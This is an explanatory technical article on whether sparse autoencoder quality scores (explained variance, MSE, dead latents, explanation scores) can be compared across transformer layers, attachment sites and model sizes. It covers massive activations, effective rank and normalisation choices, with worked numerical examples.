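# Whether interpretability quality scores can be compared across layers, sites and model sizes

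## Where interpretability tools attach to a language model, and what makes two scores comparable

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long series of vectors for each token before it predicts the next one. Each vector, computed at a particular place in the model for a particular token, is called an *activation*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what activations represent and how the model uses them. Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single coordinate is usually involved in several unrelated functions. The standard tool for this problem is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as the topic of the text or whether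 the current sentence is a question.

Researchers train each SAE for one place in one model, then grade it with several scores. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) did the same for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. What each score measures at the place where it was obtained determines whether comparing scores can show that the middle of a network is harder to interpret than the start, or a big model harder than a small one.

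### The transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with the same internal layout. Most interpretability work uses the description of that layout that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token enters the model as a vector, and this vector begins the *residual stream*, a running sum that passes through the whole network. A block contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer comes first and moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) comes second and is an ordinary feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their result back to it. Leaving out normalisation steps, one block computes

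$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus the output of every sublayer so far, and any single sublayer's output is usually a small part of that sum. The stream does no processing, but it is the only route by which one layer's results reach another, so it is crowded. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

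The attention sublayer needs a closer look, because the phrase "attention output" covers two different vectors. The sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each token $j$, a head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then forms a weighted average $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ for the current token $i$, where the weights $A_{ij}$ express how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. At this point the result still lives in the head's own small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. An output matrix $W_O$ carries it back into the residual stream. In practice the model stacks the results of all heads into one long vector $z$ and multiplies once, which gives the same answer as treating the heads separately and adding:

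$$W_O z = W_O^{1} r^{1} + W_O^{2} r^{2} + \dots$$

Researchers can attach a tool to $z$ or to $W_O z$. Together with the other sites, this gives four common attachment points in each block:

- the residual stream after the block has finished, $x_{\text{out}}$;
- the MLP output, before it joins the stream;
- the attention output before $W_O$, which is the stacked vector $z$;
- the attention output after $W_O$, which is what actually joins the stream.

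Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose $z$ because every dictionary direction in it divides into one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head contributes. This information is lost after $W_O$, which merges the slices. Both Gemma Scope releases followed them in using $z$. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the vector after $W_O$ in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. All of these papers call their site the attention output.

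Finding the same features before and after $W_O$ would not make an SAE's scores at the two sites comparable. Kissane and colleagues expected an SAE to find the same features at both, since $W_O z$ is a linear function of $z$, and they may well be right. But suppose $W_O$ triples the first coordinate of $z$ and shrinks the second to a tenth. A reconstruction that misses the first coordinate by 1 has a squared error of 1 before $W_O$ and 9 after it. One that misses the second coordinate by 1 has a squared error of 1 before $W_O$ and 0.01 after it. The two errors are equal before $W_O$ but differ by a factor of 900 after it, so training will favour different dictionaries at the two sites.

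Attachment points also vary in smaller ways. Gemma 2 normalises at the end of each sublayer as well as at the start, and Lieberum and colleagues take the MLP output after the final normalisation but the attention output before it. Some researchers also attach SAEs to the residual stream mid-block, at $x_{\text{mid}}$. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a sublayer's output from its input.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

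An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. A *latent* is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation on each token, and the number of latents $M$ is the SAE's width. The Gemma Scope widths run from about 16,000 to about a million. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over billions of tokens:

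$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, $S$, penalizes the use of many latents. The number $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

A small example shows how the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity depends on the activation's scale. Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$, the dictionary contains the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $S$ counts active latents. Using only the first direction gives $(3, 0)$, with a squared error of 1 and a total loss of $1 + \lambda$. Using both gives a perfect reconstruction and a loss of $2\lambda$, so the sparser reconstruction has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 1. If the activation is ten times longer but points in the same direction, the squared error from using only the first direction rises to 100, and the sparser reconstruction has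 the lower loss only if $\lambda$ is above 100. Raw activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Lieberum and colleagues divide the activations at each place by a fixed number before training. A given $\lambda$ then sets roughly the same trade-off everywhere.

Current SAEs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and is usually trained with a penalty on the total size of the latents' activations, to keep most latents off. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each latent, and it is trained with a penalty on the number of active latents.

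### What the scores measure

Almost every paper uses four kinds of score. Reconstruction scores measure how close $\hat{x}$ is to $x$. Loss scores measure how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ in the running model. Sparsity is measured by L0, the average number of latents active per token. Explanation scores are meant to measure whether a latent means anything to a reader. A language model writes a description of the latent from examples, and then a model uses that description to predict where the latent fires on other text. Some papers use human raters instead.

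Reconstruction and sparsity trade off against each other, so neither is very informative alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which an infinitely wide dictionary has an entry for every possible activation. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent, yet explain nothing. Careful researchers therefore train several SAEs at different sparsities and plot reconstruction against sparsity.

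There are also more specialised tests. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the best-known collection, has eight metrics, including how well a single latent detects a known concept. These tests have not settled which score to trust. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable metric for SAE quality, and McDougall and colleagues repeated the statement in 2025.

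### Four conditions for a comparison

Suppose an SAE at place A scores 0.90 and another at place B scores 0.80. To conclude that the SAE at A is better, we need the two scores to use the same formula, share a zero point and a unit, come from tasks of similar difficulty, and differ by more than the noise.

The formula is the easiest thing to check, but people still skip it. Two scores can both be called "explained variance" and be calculated differently. In *Llama Scope*, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) divide the reconstruction error by the squared length of the activation. Lieberum and colleagues divide it by the error of always guessing the average activation. Wherever the average activation is long, the Llama Scope formula gives a better score for the same reconstruction.

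Even when two percentage scores use the same formula, they are comparable only if 0% and 100% represent the same amounts of loss for both. Kissane and colleagues report how much of the model's loss an SAE recovers, on a scale where 0% is the loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Zeroing one attention output usually does modest harm, because the rest of the residual stream remains. Zeroing the whole residual stream severely damages the model's predictions. A percentage point therefore represents far more loss on the residual stream than on an attention output.

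Difficulty is harder to see because the formula doesn't show it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some models a few enormous values put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can score nearly 100% even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. One SAE in the paper explains 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. These figures are consistent, since a third of the remaining 0.1% is about 0.03 percentage points. An SAE with the same score at a place without such a direction would be far better. Milder differences of this sort are common, since activations at different places spread their variance over different numbers of dimensions.

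The last condition is that the difference between two scores must be larger than the measurement noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured the noise in SAEBench scores by running each test five times on one fixed SAE, with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five results, two single runs must differ by about $3.93\,s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. That threshold was 0.016 for the automated explanation score, which averaged 0.839. It was 0.086 for one setting of a test that removes a spurious correlation from a classifier, where the average was 0.351. A gap of 0.05 between two SAEs would therefore be solid evidence of a difference on the explanation test but very weak evidence on the classifier test.

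Repeating a measurement reduces noise but does not fix the other three problems. If two scores measure different things, averaging each over a hundred seeds will not make them comparable.

### Three comparisons that readers confuse

Comparisons of SAE scores fall into three kinds, as comparisons of thermometer readings do, and mistaking one kind for another causes much confusion. If two thermometers in the same room disagree, the difference comes from the thermometers. If one thermometer gives different readings in two rooms, the difference comes from the rooms, provided the thermometer works equally well in both. If different thermometers are read in different rooms, the difference could come from either the thermometers or the rooms.

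The cleanest comparison is between two tools at the same place in a model. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE, compared it with TopK and Gated SAEs (Gated is an earlier variant with a separate switch for each latent) on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of Gemma 2 9B, after layers 9, 20 and 31. All the SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens, and the paper compared them at matched sparsity on the same sort of text. At each place, the score's formula, zero point and difficulty were therefore the same for every SAE. Width and sparsity also affect scores. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing reconstruction error between SAEs of different widths is unfair, because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Karvonen and colleagues advise testing over a range of sparsities,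 from 20 to 200 active latents, because many scores rise or fall with sparsity regardless of the tool.

Comparing one method at two places is much less controlled than comparing two methods at one place. Kissane and colleagues give scores for every layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers. At layer 0 the SAE uses 3 active latents on average, recovers 99% of the loss, and has 97% of its sampled latents rated interpretable. At layer 8 it uses 20 latents, recovers 76%, and has 60% rated interpretable. These scores don't establish that the layer 8 SAE is worse, because layer 8 may have more to represent. Deleting the attention output also does a different amount of damage at each layer, so the two recovery percentages are measured against different baselines. The training recipe may also suit one layer better than the other. Gao and colleagues found in the same model that the best learning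 rate varied by up to a factor of two with layer and site, and that SAEs on early layers needed noticeably more training.

Sampling noise also matters here. The interpretability figures are based on 30 latents per layer, so 97% against 60% means 29 latents against 18, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Layer 9, at 77%, has 23 interpretable latents, five more than layer 8. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

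Some comparisons are between papers that differ in both the tool and where it attaches to the model. The Llama Scope paper by He and colleagues includes a table of four SAE collections. One covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and another covers only the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The GPT-4 SAEs are five sixths of the way through the model, and Gemma Scope covers every layer of two smaller models. Widths range from 16,000 to 34 million, and the training text and the function $\sigma$ also differ. The table sensibly doesn't rank the collections by quality, since a ranking based on the reconstruction score from each paper would reflect all of these differences at once.

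Researchers often complain about this situation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, attributes the difficulty of comparing methods and measuring progress to incompatible metrics. Shared benchmarks help, but they do not always separate the effect of the tool from the effect of where it is applied. In one track of the competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants submit both a method for rewriting activations and the location in the model where they apply it. All entries face the same final test, so their scores are comparable, but an entry may win because of a better method, a better location, or some of each.

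Claims of progress in SAE design rest almost entirely on comparing two tools at the same place in a model. As Chanin describes it, someone changes the sparsity penalty or the activation function and shows a small gain on the standard scores, and later work builds on whichever version won. Noise is the main danger in these comparisons, because the gains are small and each SAE is usually trained only once. Different formulas and unequal difficulty are mostly not a problem. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and on several SAEBench scores a different variant came out best in each of the three training runs. Only 7 of 34 scores separated the variants better than chance, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures.

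Retraining also changes the dictionary itself. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) shows, across several models, layers and widths, that SAEs differing only in their random seed have many latents in common, but a substantial fraction differ. The remedy is to train many copies of each SAE, which takes a lot of compute. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains 13 copies of each design and expresses the gap between two designs in units of the spread between copies, so readers can judge whether there is a gap to explain.

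A ranking of tools at one place in a model has to hold at other places before it supports a general claim. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with the alternatives at nine places in Gemma 2 9B, and it matched or beat them at each. Because they compared the tools separately at each place, only the order of the tools has to hold across places, and a given rise in loss need not mean the same thing on the residual stream as on an MLP output. They acknowledged that all nine places belong to a single model, and reported only that preliminary runs on Pythia, another model family, gave similar results.

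## How activations differ by site, layer and model size

Activations at two places in a model can differ in both length and shape. At one place, nearly all the variance may lie along a single direction, while at another it may be spread over thousands. Researchers usually correct for length before they train an SAE, but this leaves most of the differences in shape, which then affect the scores.

### Length

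In most models, the norm (length) of the residual stream grows with depth. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, measured over dozens of prompts. Over those 36 layers, this compounds to a factor of about 4.9, or 24 for the squared norm. Two SAEs with the same proportional error at layers 5 and 41 will therefore have raw squared errors that differ by a factor of about 24.

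Heimersheim and Turner favour an explanation based on normalisation, though they present it as a guess. Each sublayer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard size, so a layer cannot easily cancel what earlier layers wrote, but it can easily outweigh it by writing something slightly larger. The attention and MLP outputs did grow at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention outputs fell behind after roughly layer 30. An MLP output that makes up 10% of the stream's length at layer 5 makes up only about 2% by layer 41.

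The growth rate varies within and between models, so one cannot divide it out as a constant. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream's norm grows faster than exponentially with depth, and in some EleutherAI models it shrinks over part of the depth. The first token follows a different curve from the others, so Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages.

The growth rates also give a lower limit on how much the sublayers must add. For the stream to grow by 4.5% in a layer, the attention and MLP outputs together must be at least 4.5% as long as the stream, and that is enough only if they point exactly along it. If they were perpendicular to the stream and to each other, the same growth would take a combined length of about 30% of the stream's, since $\sqrt{1.045^2 - 1} \approx 0.30$. The measured outputs were too short for this, so they must point partly along the stream.

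### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in many language models, a few coordinates of the first token's activation can be thousands of times larger than the rest. The paper calls each of these coordinates, rather than the whole vector, a massive activation. It loosely defines one as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one example from Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the four largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, and the median was 0.2.

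These values always appear in the same few coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur only on the first token, whatever that token is. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

The huge values also start and end abruptly. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in LLaMA2-7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes them into the residual stream, and the MLP in the 31st layer writes roughly the same values with the opposite sign, which largely cancels them. They persist in between because the other layers typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those coordinates. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they last from the 7th layer to the 35th or 36th. *A Single Layer to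 Explain Them All* (2026) also describes an abrupt start within one layer, after which the direction of the affected activations barely changes. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), a single coordinate in the input to the MLP that produces the huge values controls whether they appear. A plot of SAE scores by layer can therefore jump near the start and end of the network even if the SAEs are equally good throughout.

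One very long activation is enough to dominate the variance. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on this effect. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's activation and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then a single direction holds at least

$$\frac{M}{M+R}$$

of the total squared length, and more if the other activations point partly the same way. Suppose a text has 128 tokens and the first activation is 100 times as long as each of the others. Then $M = 10{,}000$ and $R = 127$, and one direction holds at least 98.7% of the total. Subtracting the mean first, so as to get variance, hardly changes the result. In six models the paper finds first-token lengths rising by factors of 1,000 to 10,000, which would push the share higher still.

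Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether the massive activations cause this concentration by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. The first token's activation then stayed at most twice as long as those of the other tokens, and the concentration largely disappeared.

The bound also depends on text length. For the same first token, it falls from 98.7% with 128 tokens to 90.7% with 1,024. The same SAE can therefore get different explained variance scores on texts cut to different lengths. Delisle and Tan cut their texts at 128 tokens, whereas Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024 and excluded special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, from the averages.

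Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the largest direction in the middle of ten models. It ranged from 70% in Gemma 2 9B to 99.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B, two models of similar size. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, it was 93%, 96% and 96%. This suggests that the share depends far more on model family than on the number of parameters. It also varied with depth in a separate run on Pythia-1.4B, from 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 to 11% at the final layer, as would be expected if late layers cancel the massive activations.

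Leaving out the first token cut the share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share stayed at 99.7% because that model also has massive activations elsewhere in the text. Excluding the first token can therefore make explained variance comparable between places in one model but barely help in another.

### Counting dimensions

Papers often summarise the spread of variance as a number of dimensions, but they do not all count the same way. Take the principal directions of a set of activations, meaning the perpendicular directions that account for as much variance as possible in order. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation along the $k$-th direction and $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2$ the variance. The *effective rank* turns the standard deviations into proportions and takes the exponential of their entropy:

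$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Some authors use the variances $\lambda_k$ in place of $\sigma_k$ in the first formula and keep the name. The *participation ratio* is

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

All three versions give $n$ when the variance is equal along $n$ directions, and 1 when it lies along one.

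They differ greatly when one direction accounts for most of the variance. Suppose a set of activations has a standard deviation of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 1,000 others. The total variance is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

| Measure | Value for the same 1,001 directions |
|---|---|
| Effective rank from standard deviations | 724 |
| Effective rank from variances | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1.2 |

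In the first measure, the large direction gets 100 of 1,100 units of weight, so the 1,000 small ones mostly determine the result. In the second, it gets 10,000 of 11,000. The participation ratio squares the variances, so the small directions contribute almost nothing. If we delete the large direction, all three measures give exactly 1,000. A participation ratio near 1 therefore doesn't show that an activation carries little information, since hundreds of smaller directions may still carry information about the text.

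### The low rank of attention outputs

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, used the first of these measures to compare sites, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected 10 million activations at each site. The effective rank was around 90% of the available dimensions for the residual stream and MLP outputs, but about 60% for attention outputs. At layer 15, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank was about 3,600 for the residual stream and 2,500 for the attention output.

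These numbers and Delisle and Tan's can both be right, even though Delisle and Tan found 97% of the variance along one direction in the middle of the same model. Wang and colleagues dropped activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the average, which should remove the tokens with massive activations. Any dominant direction that remains also has little effect on their version of effective rank.

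Here, $z$ is the vector before $W_O$ and the attention output is the vector after it. Wang and colleagues split the output's variance along each direction into a part from the heads' results and a part from $W_O$. In the directions with the least variance, $W_O$ accounted for most of the reduction. Because $z$ has a higher effective rank than the attention output, training SAEs on $z$, as Gemma Scope does, is a different task from training them on the attention output, as Llama Scope does.

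Wang and colleagues call the pattern universal, but their appendix contains exceptions in which the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output. In Qwen3 8B on computer code, the effective rank was 2,000 for the residual stream and 2,410 for the attention output. In Qwen3 4B on general text, the figures were 990 and 1,122. Attention outputs still had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in all six additional combinations of model and text shown in the appendix.

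Low rank is associated with *dead latents*, which Wang and colleagues define as latents that never fire over 10 million tokens. They first saw the link in the released Llama Scope SAEs, then trained their own SAEs at two sites, three layers, three widths and three levels of sparsity. Each cell below gives the percentages of dead latents at widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, in that order.

| Layer and site (effective rank) | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
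|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output (2,351) | 84.8 / 90.3 / 94.0 | 67.0 / 75.7 / 83.0 | 49.9 / 57.0 / 64.8 |
| 7, residual stream (3,664) | 1.6 / 6.7 / 17.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 15, attention output (2,506) | 68.7 / 79.9 / 87.2 | 41.7 / 54.7 / 67.4 | 15.1 / 25.6 / 37.1 |
| 15, residual stream (3,611) | 27.0 / 45.7 / 61.3 | 1.7 / 8.0 / 18.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.4 |
| 23, attention output (2,654) | 58.5 / 70.5 / 78.8 | 41.6 / 56.7 / 67.1 | 21.9 / 39.0 / 52.7 |
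| 23, residual stream (3,634) | 0.1 / 0.3 / 1.4 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 |

At every layer and setting, the attention-output SAE has more dead latents than the residual-stream SAE, which undermines any comparison between sites at equal width. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, the SAE on the layer 7 attention output has about 3,200 latents that ever fire, while the one on the layer 23 residual stream has about 32,700. Widening the layer 7 SAE from 16,384 to 65,536 latents adds only about 1,400 live ones.

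Effective rank can't fully explain the differences in dead latents. The three residual streams differ by less than 2% in effective rank, yet at the middle width and an L0 of 32, their share of dead latents ranges from 0.3% to 46%. Wang and colleagues say they found a correlation and that the mechanism is unresolved, although elsewhere in the paper they call low rank a root cause.

The dictionary's vectors normally start out random in the full space, and many of them point in directions along which the activations hardly vary. Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, finds the directions along which the activations vary most, usually the top 768, and projects the random dictionary onto them before training. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. Wang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with the standard fix for dead latents, an auxiliary loss that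 trains them to help with reconstruction. The figures are averages over three runs for the layer 15 attention output, with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token.

| Training | Dead latents | Normalised squared error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Reviving half the dictionary lowered the reconstruction error by only 5%. A large number of dead latents shows that much of the dictionary is wasted, but it is a poor measure of how much worse the reconstruction is. At layer 7, the new method left 5,308 latents dead and the auxiliary loss left 98, yet the new method had the lower error.

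With about a million latents, Wang and colleagues also needed an optimiser that updates only the latents that fired. Together with the initialisation, it cut dead latents from 87% to below 1%. The initialisation did little for an SAE on the layer 15 residual stream, and it failed when training started with many active latents and gradually reduced the number. Starting from a random subspace made results worse, which is good evidence that the starting directions matter. This doesn't prove that low rank causes dead latents, since the auxiliary loss revives nearly all of them without any information about the subspace.

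### How each sublayer changes the stream's rank

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measures the effective rank of the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP. On average, attention raised it by 5.4% (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%) and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). Attention can raise the stream's effective rank even when its own output is low-rank, if that output adds variance in directions where the stream had little.

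The percentages come from only two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three multiple-choice datasets, although the signs agreed in all six combinations of model and dataset. They apply only to the layer where the effective rank is lowest. Eliasof also computes the rank from variances, separately for each prompt, so it can't exceed the number of tokens in the prompt. These values are on a different scale from the thousands that Wang and colleagues report.

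In Qwen 2.5 7B, the layer of lowest rank is about a ninth of the way through the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that the MLPs that create massive activations in this model are at almost the same depth, in the fourth and fifth of 28 layers. The massive activations may be enough to explain the drop in rank after the MLP, though Eliasof does not test this. If so, the result is more about a few unusual tokens than about attention and MLPs in general.

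### What rescaling removes

Lieberum and colleagues choose the fixed number by which they divide the activations at each place so that the squared length averages 1:

$$x' = \frac{x}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\text{mean of } \lVert x \rVert_2^2}.$$

This division removes the residual stream's growth with depth and the difference in typical activation length between sites. It doesn't change the share of variance along the largest direction, the effective rank or the participation ratio, because it scales every direction equally.

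As a result, a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ does not always set the same trade-off at two rescaled places. In the earlier example of a first token 100 times as long as the other 127, the dominant direction accounts for 98.7% of the total squared length, and ordinary variation between tokens accounts for the other 1.3%. An extra latent that captures a tenth of the ordinary variation reduces the average squared error by only 0.0013, compared with 0.1 at a place without a dominant direction. Relative to the reduction in error, the same penalty is therefore about eighty times as large for ordinary content where there is a dominant direction. Lieberum and colleagues avoid part of this problem by excluding start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens from training. A long average activation has a similar effect, since the rescaling fixes the mean squared length and not the variance.

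Other kinds of normalisation remove more. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 rescale each token's activation separately, so a first token can no longer outweigh the rest because of its large norm. Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs in both the original and rescaled spaces. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU in the original space and 1.03 times in the rescaled space.

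Whitening goes further and gives every direction about the same variance. On Qwen 2.5 7B it lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but multiplied the total error in the original space by 2.4. An SAE that reconstructs most of the content better would therefore get a worse ordinary score. Delisle and Tan's method, which removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back afterwards, lowered the error outside that direction by 38% and also lowered the total error.

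None of these methods equalises how much the model's output depends on each part of an activation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at a single layer, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their average values was also harmless, because they hardly vary from one text to another. An SAE can therefore reconstruct them with what is effectively a constant, and be scored as explaining nearly all the variance at that place.

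Rescaling also hides the difference in size between a sublayer's output and the residual stream it is added to. Suppose an MLP output is a tenth as long as the stream, and an SAE at each site misses 20% of its input's squared length. After rescaling, the two errors are equal. Before rescaling, the MLP SAE's error is 0.2% of the stream's squared length, a hundred times smaller than the stream SAE's error.

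## Reconstruction error and explained variance

The simplest reconstruction score is the *mean squared error* (MSE), which averages the squared distance $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over tokens. Some code also averages over coordinates. MSE depends on the norm of the activations, so it can rank sites differently from a score that corrects for norm.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, report both kinds of score. They removed half the weights from the attention and MLP sublayers of Gemma 2 2B, trained new SAEs at three sites in layer 12, and scored them with SAEBench.

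| Site | MSE | Explained variance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.025 | 0.859 | 0.930 |
| MLP output | 0.352 | 0.750 | 0.867 |
| Residual stream | 1.492 | 0.883 | 0.938 |

The residual-stream SAE has about 60 times the MSE of the attention SAE, but it explains a slightly larger share of the variance at its site. Dividing each MSE by the unexplained share gives the variance at each site, which is about 0.18 for the attention output and 12.8 for the residual stream. The residual-stream SAE has the larger error mainly because its target has about 70 times the variance.

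### The formulas and what leaves them unchanged

Most papers correct for this by dividing the squared error by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation $\mu$. Summing over tokens $t$ gives the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

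An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. An SAE can do worse than the mean, which makes its explained variance negative.

Two other scores compare the reconstruction with the activation itself, token by token. The *relative error norm* is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, and *cosine similarity* measures how closely the two vectors point the same way:

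$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert \hat{x} \rVert}.$$

The table shows what happens to each score when the same change is made to every activation and its reconstruction.

| Score | Multiply by a constant | Add a constant vector | Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | changes | same | same |
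| FVU and explained variance | same | same | same |
| Relative error norm | same | changes | same |
| Cosine similarity | same | changes | same |

Only FVU stays the same under all three changes, which is a good reason to prefer it for comparisons between places. But all four scores change under a transformation that stretches some directions more than others, as the output matrix $W_O$ does to the attention heads' results.

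Cosine similarity also stays the same if the reconstruction changes length but the activation does not. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. A reconstruction that pointed in the same direction as the activation but was 10% shorter would have a cosine similarity of 1 and a relative error of 0.1.

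### One name for several formulas

Lieberum and colleagues use the formula above, averaging the squared error over tokens before they divide. The Llama Scope formula of He and colleagues does not subtract the mean:

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

If both formulas use totals over all tokens, they have a simple relationship. Let $V$ be the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Then

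$$\text{uncentred FVU} = \text{FVU} \times \frac{V}{V + \lVert \mu \rVert^2}.$$

The last factor is the same for every SAE at a given place, so the two formulas always rank SAEs there in the same order. This factor differs between places, so the formulas can rank two places in opposite orders.

Even with the same denominator, the result depends on whether one averages the per-token ratios or divides one average by another. The equation in He and colleagues' paper covers a single token, so it doesn't show which method they use. SAEBench has used both. Its output, as Gupte and colleagues list it, contains an "explained variance" and a "legacy" version, labelled as an incorrect formula that SAEBench used previously. The old formula divided each token's squared error by that token's own squared distance from the mean, then averaged the ratios.

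Suppose one token has a squared distance from the mean of 100 and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. Dividing the totals gives an FVU of 10.5/101, or 10.4%. Averaging the two ratios, 10% and 50%, gives 30%. Averaging the ratios prevents one token with an enormous activation from dominating the score, but a token very close to the mean can dominate instead, because its denominator is near zero. For different SAEs at a single layer, the two methods tend to give roughly proportional FVUs, but the ratio between them varies from layer to layer.

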